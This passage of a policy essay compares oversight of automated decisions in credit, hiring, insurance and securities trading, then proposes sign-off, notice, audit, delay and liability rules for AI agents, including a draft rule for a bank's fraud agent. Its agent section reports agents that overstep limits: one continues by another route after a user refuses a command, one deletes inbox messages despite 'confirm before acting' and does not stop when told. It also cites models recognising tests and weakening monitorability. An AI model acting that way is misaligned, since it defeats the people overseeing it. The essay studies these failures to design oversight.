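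In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's bulletin, reports that it also withdrew several other pieces of guidance on credit denials by AI. The withdrawal did not repeal the duty. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), by the law firm Venable, advises lenders to check their policies against the underlying law and notes that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue. The official statement that complexity is no excuse is no longer in effect, but the words "actually considered or scored" still support that reading.

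There is little public evidence on these notices. Many mortgage lenders must report their reasons for denials to the government under a separate law, so researchers can count how often lenders give each reason. They can't tell from this data whether those reasons match the factors the model used. To find out, an examiner would have to rerun the model with the stated factor changed, as she could with an insurer's tool.

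In a comment letter, the American Financial Services Association, a trade group for consumer lenders, writes that a fixed rule, such as a minimum credit score or a bar on applicants with a recent bankruptcy, often determines the outcome in high-volume lending (AFSA, 2026). The group wanted regulators to treat such rules leniently, but the claim is plausible, and it suggests that the honest reason for a denial is often easy to write. An applicant denied for a low credit score still needs to know why the score was low, though. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. This covers part of the gap that the European court found in the SCHUFA case.

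A good reason for a denial is also more useful to a borrower than to many patients, because the borrower can correct her credit file, change her finances or apply to another lender next week. The 79-year-old woman with Medicare Advantage and a broken hip can't realistically change insurers before she needs the nursing facility, so she needs a fast appeal as well as a reason.

### California's and Colorado's general rules

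California and Colorado have written rules for automated decisions across several sectors, and both sets apply from January 1, 2027. California's are regulations under its consumer privacy law. Colorado's are in *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which replaced the state's general AI act in May 2026, before that act had taken effect. Both sets cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care services, and Colorado's also covers insurance and public benefits. The table draws on Senate Bill 26-189 and on a comparison in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals.

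| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue | Companies and nonprofits of any size |
| Which tools count | Those that replace human decision-making | Those that "materially influence" a decision |
| Notice before the decision | How the tool works and how to opt out | That the company uses such a tool, which a public posting can satisfy |
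| Information afterward | How the tool used the person's data and what it produced, on request | The decision and the tool's role in it, within 30 days of a refusal |
| Human review | An opt-out or an appeal to a person with power to reverse the decision, with exceptions | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

California's and Colorado's rules differ most in how they treat human involvement. In California, a tool falls outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyzes that output along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's act can apply even when such a reviewer makes the decision, if the output was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome.

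Suppose an employer's software ranks 87 job applicants and a recruiter invites the top ten to interviews. If she only glances at the ranking, both states' rules probably apply. If she also reads the résumés and has the authority to choose someone else, California's rules no longer apply, and the 77 people she rejects lose the notice and appeal. In Colorado the employer may still owe all 77 an explanation. California's exemption rewards real human involvement, but a company can claim it just by asserting that its recruiters meet the test. Regulators would have to check what the recruiters did, as they would with an insurer's physicians.

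Colorado's attorney general has proposed a way to show that a tool influenced a decision without evidence of what the decision-maker was thinking. The October draft of the state's rules would create a presumption that the tool materially influenced the decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, explains that under the earlier August draft, a recruiter who hired from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

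Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer may reach the tool's answer on independent grounds, he argues, and the presumption would then penalize accuracy. The SCHUFA test has the same difficulty, and the Chamber is right that agreement alone proves little. But a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently reviewed substantial information, or that a consistently applied cutoff determined the result. The presumption therefore gives companies a reason to record the reviewer's own answer before she sees the tool's, which a sole-basis ban does not. It also gives them a reason to have reviewers disagree with the tool occasionally just to appear independent.

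Colorado's act excludes tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A summary that omitted an applicant's best qualification could change the outcome as much as a low score, but the employer might not have to give her notice.

Colorado defines human review well. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have training and authority, and not "default to the system output." But a large employer might use the phrase "commercially reasonable" to refuse everyone who asks for review. If it rejected 10,000 applicants and 11.5 percent asked for review, the rate at which patients and providers appealed Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the reviews would take about 190 hours at ten minutes each. That is a modest cost for a company hiring on such a scale, and the final rules could state that a cost of that size does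 not by itself justify refusing review.

The state's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), went further than the act on the reasons companies must give. A company would fail to comply if it couldn't explain how the tool influenced the decision. That would put much the same position that the CFPB withdrew into state rules. A lender that already sends a federal credit notice could add the Colorado information to it instead of sending a separate one.

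California also requires a business to write a risk assessment before using such a tool for significant decisions. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025), the assessment must cover the tool's purpose, data, risks, safeguards and expected benefits. The requirement resembles Ben Green's proposal that an agency justify an algorithm before using it, except that the business assesses itself and the public doesn't review the result.

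Neither state's rules will help people much when their health insurer denies care. California's list leaves out insurance, and Colorado exempts health insurers from most of the general act and covers utilization review in a separate statute.

Compliance with Colorado's act can't be measured before January, and the state may not be able to enforce it immediately. The legal news site LawFuel reported in June that a stay in xAI's lawsuit also covers the new act. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company can file up to 28 days after the state completes its rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described enforcement as suspended in October. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

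After that, only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. For the first budget year, which ends six months after the act takes effect, the legislature gave the office $46,190, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one employee's time. The office must report its enforcement actions and cure notices each January from 2028, but this requirement expires at the start of 2030, so the act guarantees only two reports. Because the office has so little staff for this work, low numbers in those reports could mean that companies complied or that the office did not look for violations.

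### Limits on trades that no person can approve in time

Trading software can send more than a thousand orders in a second, so a person can't review each one the way a recruiter or a physician can review a file. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The rule requires automated checks that block an order before it leaves the broker if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicates another order. The broker generally has to control these checks itself and can't leave them to the customer.

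Under this rule, people still decide in advance what limits to set. The software applies those limits to every order.

The SEC's 2013 order against the brokerage Knight Capital, the agency's first case under the rule, describes what can happen without such limits. Before trading began on August 1, 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When trading began, an obsolete function on that server sent orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. It traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million.

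That is about 1,500 orders a second. A person spending ten seconds on each approval would have needed more than 11,000 hours. Staff also failed to stop the software once it was running. Knight's systems had sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Employees then removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made things worse.

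Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, reaching about $6.65 billion by the end. At that pace, a connected limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. If Knight had lost the same proportion on $2 million of shares as it did on the full amount, the mistake would have cost about $140,000.

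A similar limit could have exposed Cigna's use of PxDx. If the system had allowed each doctor no more than 60 denials an hour, signing 300,000 would have taken at least 5,000 hours instead of about 100, making denials much more expensive. But a limit on volume doesn't distinguish wrongful denials from correct ones. Brokers can cap their total exposure in dollars, while a single denial within any reasonable cap can still send a patient home too early.

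Brokers also have a stronger incentive than insurers to prevent software errors. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost through its own mistake, so a broker has good reason to want these checks even if the SEC never inspects it. An insurer usually saves money when its software wrongly denies care, so a legislature that applied the trading rule to insurers would need much stronger enforcement.

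Outsiders can't easily judge whether brokers comply with the market access rule. Brokers must review their controls every year and have their chief executive certify them, but they don't have to publish the review or the certificate. The public mostly learns about failures from enforcement orders and from losses too large to hide. A certificate also may not confirm that the controls comply. The SEC found that the one Knight's chief executive signed a few months before the losses confirmed only that the firm had processes for complying with the rule.

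## Carrying the mechanisms over to AI agents

Review software helps an insurer decide one patient's request at a time. An AI agent working for a company may read an email, look up an invoice, change a supplier's bank details and send the money, all in one session. Three mistakes by such agents show which mechanisms from the insurance laws would also work for agents. A builder's agent pays $48,000 to an account number it took from a fraudulent email. An employer's agent rejects 370 of 400 job applicants after misreading some of their résumés. A clinic asks its agent to remove duplicate patient records, and the agent deletes 3,000 records that were not duplicates.

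### Six differences from a coverage denial

| | Coverage denial | Payment | Hiring rejection | Deletion of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one identifiable decision? | Usually, with a written notice | The transfer, though an earlier step may contain the mistake | Often only a low rank and no reply | One command can cover thousands of records |
| Is refusal the harmful direction? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, for the applicant | No |
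| Can someone reverse it? | Yes, but not the delay in care | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Until the employer fills the job | Only if a copy exists |
| How many occur? | 4.1 million in Medicare Advantage in 2024 | Perhaps hundreds a day at one company | Hundreds for one vacancy | Thousands in seconds |
| Does a licensed profession exist? | Medicine | None for approving payments | None | None |
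| Does the affected person know, and can she appeal? | Yes, to both | The supplier notices the missing money and can complain | She knows the result but seldom has an appeal | She may never find out |

Someone drafting a law on AI agents most needs to know whether wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals do the harm. Utilization review laws let software approve care and reserve denials for clinicians, because a wrongful refusal hurts the patient. If a legislature copied that rule for agents that make payments, a person would check the invoices the agent declined to pay but not the payments it made. The rule suits hiring better, because a refusal hurts the applicant. Some decisions can do harm either way. If a bank's agent wrongly freezes an account, the owner can't pay her rent, and if it wrongly leaves the account open, a thief may empty it.

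The decision that needs review is also harder to find. The builder's agent made its mistake when it accepted the new account number, perhaps two days before it paid. A manager who approves the transfer sees a familiar supplier and the right amount. To catch the mistake, he would have had to check the change of bank details, much as a regulator has to look at who sets an insurer's review dates as well as who signs the denial.

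One advantage agents have over medicine is that engineers can make some of their mistakes reversible. Nobody can give back the week of therapy that the woman with the broken hip lost, but the clinic can have its agent move records to a store where staff can recover them for 30 days, instead of deleting them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, recommends checkpoints and rollback so that users can undo unwanted effects instead of catching every problem in advance. Rollback can't undo some actions, such as emailing a record to a stranger.

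California can require a reviewer "competent" in the clinical issues because licensing boards already certify physicians. No board certifies people to approve an AI agent's deletions, so a rule has to specify the reviewer's training, authority and access to records. Such a reviewer also doesn't risk losing a license by approving every request.

### How closely people supervise agents

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks. They may review plans more carefully than commands,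 or they may have more opinions about them.

Anthropic also ran a direct test, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, in which a second model screens each action, blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked only six commands that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6 percent.

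Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run without interruption. The testers also weren't risking their own codebases, and those who got through 50 requests may have been working faster from the start. Even so, 13.6 percent is below the 20 percent assumed as the pessimistic case in the earlier calculation of how many wrongful denials a clinician would catch.

Many users no longer review individual actions. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, which summarizes a February 2026 study by the company, reports that the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20 percent among new users to more than 40 percent among those with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9 percent of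 turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's own text, notes that the default setting asks about every action, so part of the rise may reflect people adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit. A user who refuses a command may block only one way of doing the same thing, whereas a physician who rejects a recommended denial normally settles that request.

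*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. A collection of reports can't show how often agents damage users' files.

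People outside the software industry did somewhat better in a simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through 18 actions on a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second saw only the actions a model had flagged, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

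The table gives the share of people who approved four of the seven unrequested actions when asked.

| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Asked after an automated check | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Call the airport about the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |

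People who decided on everything blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower for those with standing rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. The last column overstates their leniency a little, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see the request. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. No group felt reliably more in control than another, so users' confidence would not have revealed the weaker protection.

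The second group saw 10 requests instead of 18 and blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the first group, so fewer requests did not make people more careful here.

### Sign-off

A drafter can keep the central idea of the clinician requirement, that a named person with authority must make the decisions that can do serious harm, but has to change which decisions those are. For the builder, they are decisions about new or changed bank details. For the clinic, they are decisions about deletions that staff can't undo. The approval request should also describe the action's effect, such as "Delete 3,212 patient records; no backup exists", because a line of code doesn't give a manager enough information to refuse.

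Anthropic's experiment is the best argument against any such requirement. If an automated check catches 89 percent of dangerous commands and a person adds less than one percentage point, human review seems to add expense but little protection. Automated checks have done worse in other tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which an earlier version of the check missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81 percent. But human reviewers catch so little that the software's poor performance is only a weak argument for requiring them.

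A better reply is that Anthropic's testers had only text to read. The wording of a command can show that it is dangerous, but a transfer to a fraudulent account looks exactly like a transfer to a real one, and the manager can tell them apart only by phoning the supplier on a number he already had. Similarly, someone has to open the misread résumé to catch the error. A sign-off rule for agents should therefore let software do the first screening and require the reviewer to obtain or examine something the request doesn't contain. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

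### Disclosure

Lenders' notices must give the factors actually considered, and that standard suits agents because it rules out a reason that another program wrote afterward. Deciding who should receive the notice is harder with agents. An insurer knows which patient it has refused, but the clinic's agent affected 3,000 people who had no request pending, and the clinic may need the deleted records to identify them.

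A notice also helps only if the person can use it to get the decision corrected. Stewart lists five ways a challenge to an automated decision can fail. The person may get no reason, a reason without evidence, evidence but no forum to present it in, a forum without standards for deciding, or a victory that corrects nothing. Most hiring rejections fail at the first or second step. For example, an applicant told that she lacked "relevant experience" can't compare herself with the people the employer interviewed.

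A regulator can make that comparison. In a case that iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used the results for many applicants to show that the company's hiring software filtered out people over 55. No single rejection letter, however honest, would have revealed this. For hiring agents, reporting results by group to a regulator may be more useful than individual notices.

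Companies can object that an agent takes so many actions that people would ignore notices about them, as many users already ignore permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes a related point, that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. The objection is valid for routine steps, which a company can log without notifying anyone. It can send notices only when an action takes away someone's money, job prospects, records or access to a service.

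### Audit rights

In late 2026, two leading AI developers began giving outsiders much deeper access, and these arrangements are the closest thing to an insurance examination of an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

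The terms of embedded evaluations vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work checking the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can say publicly which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of its chief executive's September pledge of employee-level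 access.

These evaluators can see things that state insurance examiners may never have asked for, such as training data and a model's unedited reasoning, but they depend on the company's consent, whereas Texas's insurance commissioner can inspect an insurer's review software "at any time." Few people would call a review an audit if UnitedHealth could approve the examiner's staff, decline her requests and remove confidential evidence from her report.

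The first results show a drawback of relying on a company's consent for outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help competitors, which is a legitimate concern. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

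Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last problem is the most serious, and better evaluators would not fix it. A statute could fix it by giving a regulator the right of access and letting the regulator appoint METR or a similar organization to do the work. The companies' pilots would then be useful preparation, since the companies are using them to work out how outsiders can handle secret material on site.

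AI agents add a difficulty for examiners because they might recognize a planted case. An insurer's staff may also spot one, but its software doesn't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic analyzed the model's internal workings and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. It did not report whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made.

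An agent's good score on an announced test is weak evidence about its ordinary conduct. An examiner can avoid much of this problem by randomly sampling actions the agent has already taken for real customers, as she would sample denials. The model might have mistaken some of that work for a test too, but the sample would still show how it treated customers. She should also rely more on what the agent did than on its written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

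### Deadlines

Insurers must meet deadlines because slow answers hurt patients. AI agents are rarely slow, so a law governing them should instead require the agent to wait before taking an irreversible step and the company responsible for it to respond quickly to complaints.

The builder's bank, for instance, could hold any first payment to a new account for 24 hours, giving the real supplier or the manager time to object. The clinic's 30-day store does the same for deletions. Businesses will answer that they bought agents for their speed, and a supplier who needs the money today can fairly complain. The disruption depends on how many actions the delay covers. If a company makes 500 payments a day and 15 go to new accounts, the rule slows 3 percent of them, and the manager can release an urgent one after a phone call.

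A deadline for human replies needs a consequence, or companies will miss it. The simplest consequence is that the agent's action lapses when the deadline passes. That works for a freeze or a rejection, but it doesn't recover money the agent has already sent.

### Liability

A builder whose AI agent pays $48,000 to a thief loses that money himself, so he has a strong reason to supervise the agent, as brokers do with their trading software. But an employer loses almost nothing when its agent rejects a good applicant whom it never hears from again. Legislatures need liability rules most in cases like the employer's, where the company saves money and an outsider is harmed.

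Written promises can also be a check on the use of AI agents. The contract claim that survived in the UnitedHealth case rests on a statement that physicians would make the decisions. An employer or bank that promises human review but lets an AI agent decide would run a similar risk of being sued. A company can avoid that risk by promising nothing, so a statute would have to require the promise.

Companies that use agents can't foresee each action of a model built by someone else. They will cite this as a reason to reject strict liability, and they will also say that it would scare them away from useful tools. But they choose what the agent can access. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from the model's capabilities, and Claude Code already lets organizations add actions that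 its automated check will never approve. If the clinic gave its agent permission to permanently delete records when it only needed to flag them, the clinic should pay. It can recover part of the cost from the developer if the agent got around a limit that the developer had said would hold.

A company may also try to blame whoever clicked "approve." In Yan's third group, a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A liability rule should count that approval as a defense for the company only if the person had the relevant records, enough time and the power to refuse.

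### A draft rule for a bank's agent

Suppose a bank uses an agent to look for fraud. On an average day the agent takes 10,000 actions, mostly looking up transactions, sending customers questions and adding notes to files, and it freezes 800 accounts. A proper review of any action takes six minutes. The figures in this example are invented, except those credited to a study or to Medicare Advantage.

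| What people review | Reviews a day | Hours | Reviewers at seven hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 1,000 | 143 |
| Freezes only | 800 | 80 | 12 |

Reviewing everything would cost about twelve times as much, and the reviewers would spend 92 percent of their time on actions that lock nobody out. They would probably also become less attentive, if they behaved like Anthropic's testers. The draft therefore concentrates on freezes.

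| Part | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Scope | A freeze is anything the bank's software does that keeps a customer from using her own money for more than an hour in one day. Shorter holds count together. Contractors' software is included. |
| Reviewer | The agent may freeze an account immediately. The freeze ends after four hours unless a trained employee with the power to lift it confirms it. She must look at the transactions themselves and try to phone the customer. The bank may not reward her for agreeing with the agent. |
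| Notice | Within 15 minutes the bank tells the customer that it has frozen the account, which payments led to this and how to reach a person. If the law forbids giving the reason, the bank gives it to the regulator. |
| Log | The bank keeps a record of every action, including attempts that a limit blocked, for three years. |
| Audit sample | Each quarter the regulator draws 200 freezes and 200 other actions at random, and people from outside the bank review them. |
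| Automatic limits | A separate program, which the agent cannot change, stops it after 50 freezes in ten minutes or 840 in a day. The agent can't close accounts. |
| Remedy | If the bank lifts a confirmed freeze without having found fraud, it pays the customer $100 for each day and any late fees, whether or not she asks. If one fault caused several freezes, it reopens them all. |

The agent acts first in this draft because a thief can empty an account in minutes. An insurer has no comparable reason to deny care before a clinician has reviewed the case. The four-hour limit requires some of the twelve reviewers to work at night.

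The daily cap is 840 freezes because twelve reviewers working seven hours each can do that many six-minute reviews. Without a cap, a surge to 3,000 freezes would leave reviewers less than two minutes per case, and they would probably confirm whatever they saw. In a real wave of fraud, 840 freezes may be too few, so the rule should let a named manager raise the cap for a day after calling in more staff and recording the reason.

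The limits have to be enforced outside the agent. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting," but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A separate program can block an agent's commands even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

For the log, Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, lists what a record needs if an auditor is to repeat a check without the company's help: the claim, the source, the method of checking, who or what did the checking, the time and the result. Suppose the agent froze an account because of "three transfers to new recipients in ten minutes." The auditor can fetch the transaction record and check for those transfers. A digital fingerprint of the record, taken at the time, shows whether anybody has changed it since. She can't confirm in the same way that three such transfers were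 good evidence of fraud. The outside reviewers need to judge that, since rerunning the model may not settle it when its answers can vary.

As with denials, a sample of 200 freezes is enough to show whether the bank has a serious problem. The regulator can also plant wrong freezes in the queue. This tests the reviewers rather than the agent, so it matters less whether the agent can recognize a test.

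### What the remedy does to the bank's incentives

Suppose 80 of the 800 freezes are mistakes. If the reviewers caught them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would lift 11 and confirm 69. Suppose 12-minute reviews would raise the catch rate to 80 percent, leaving 16 mistaken freezes in place. The longer reviews would take another 80 hours a day, which would cost $3,200 at $40 an hour.

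If each confirmed mistake lasts a day and costs the bank $100, longer reviews save the bank $5,300 a day in payments, which gives it a reason to fund them. But if customers have to claim the money and only 11.5 percent do, the same share of denials that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, the saving falls to about $610 a day and the bank is better off with hurried reviews. Making payment automatic therefore matters more than the exact sum.

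As banks can point out, many of these freezes were reasonable at the time, even though they turned out to be wrong, so the payment shouldn't count as a finding of fault. It makes the company that chose the imperfect system bear the loss from a wrongful freeze, instead of the customer who couldn't buy groceries.

### How the bank could evade the rule

A bank that wanted fewer reviews could have its agent raise a customer's "risk level" instead of freezing the account, and have a second program block every account above a certain level. The draft covers this because it defines a freeze by what happens to the customer, but only if the daily cap applies to the whole bank. If each agent had its own cap, the bank could get five times the cap by running five agents.

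It could also keep the account open but make it useless, for example by asking the customer to prove her identity before every payment. She could technically still use her money, so the bank would say it hadn't frozen the account. The audit sample includes 200 other actions partly to find such cases, but a sample of that size could easily miss rare ones, and customer complaints would be a better way to find them.

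Hurried review is harder to prevent. The bank could employ three reviewers instead of twelve, each with about a minute and a half per case, but this would be visible in the log. To hide the hurry, a bank could employ all twelve, let them leave each file open for six minutes without reading it closely, and promote the ones who rarely disagreed with the agent. Planted mistakes or interviews with former employees could expose that.

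Because the remedy makes the bank pay when it lifts a confirmed freeze without having found fraud, the bank may avoid paying by keeping doubtful freezes in place, or by having an employee close the account and mail the customer a check. The rule should set a time limit, say ten days, after which the bank must lift the freeze unless it has shown its evidence to the regulator. It should also treat closing the account as continuing the freeze, and bar the bank from making customers waive the payment in the account agreement.

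The bank might respond by freezing fewer accounts. It would need fewer reviewers and make fewer payments, but some customers would lose their savings to thieves the agent had detected but not stopped. The draft does not prevent this. A regulator would have to start from customers' fraud reports, check what the agent had recorded about each account before the fraud, and make the bank repay the losses it could have prevented.
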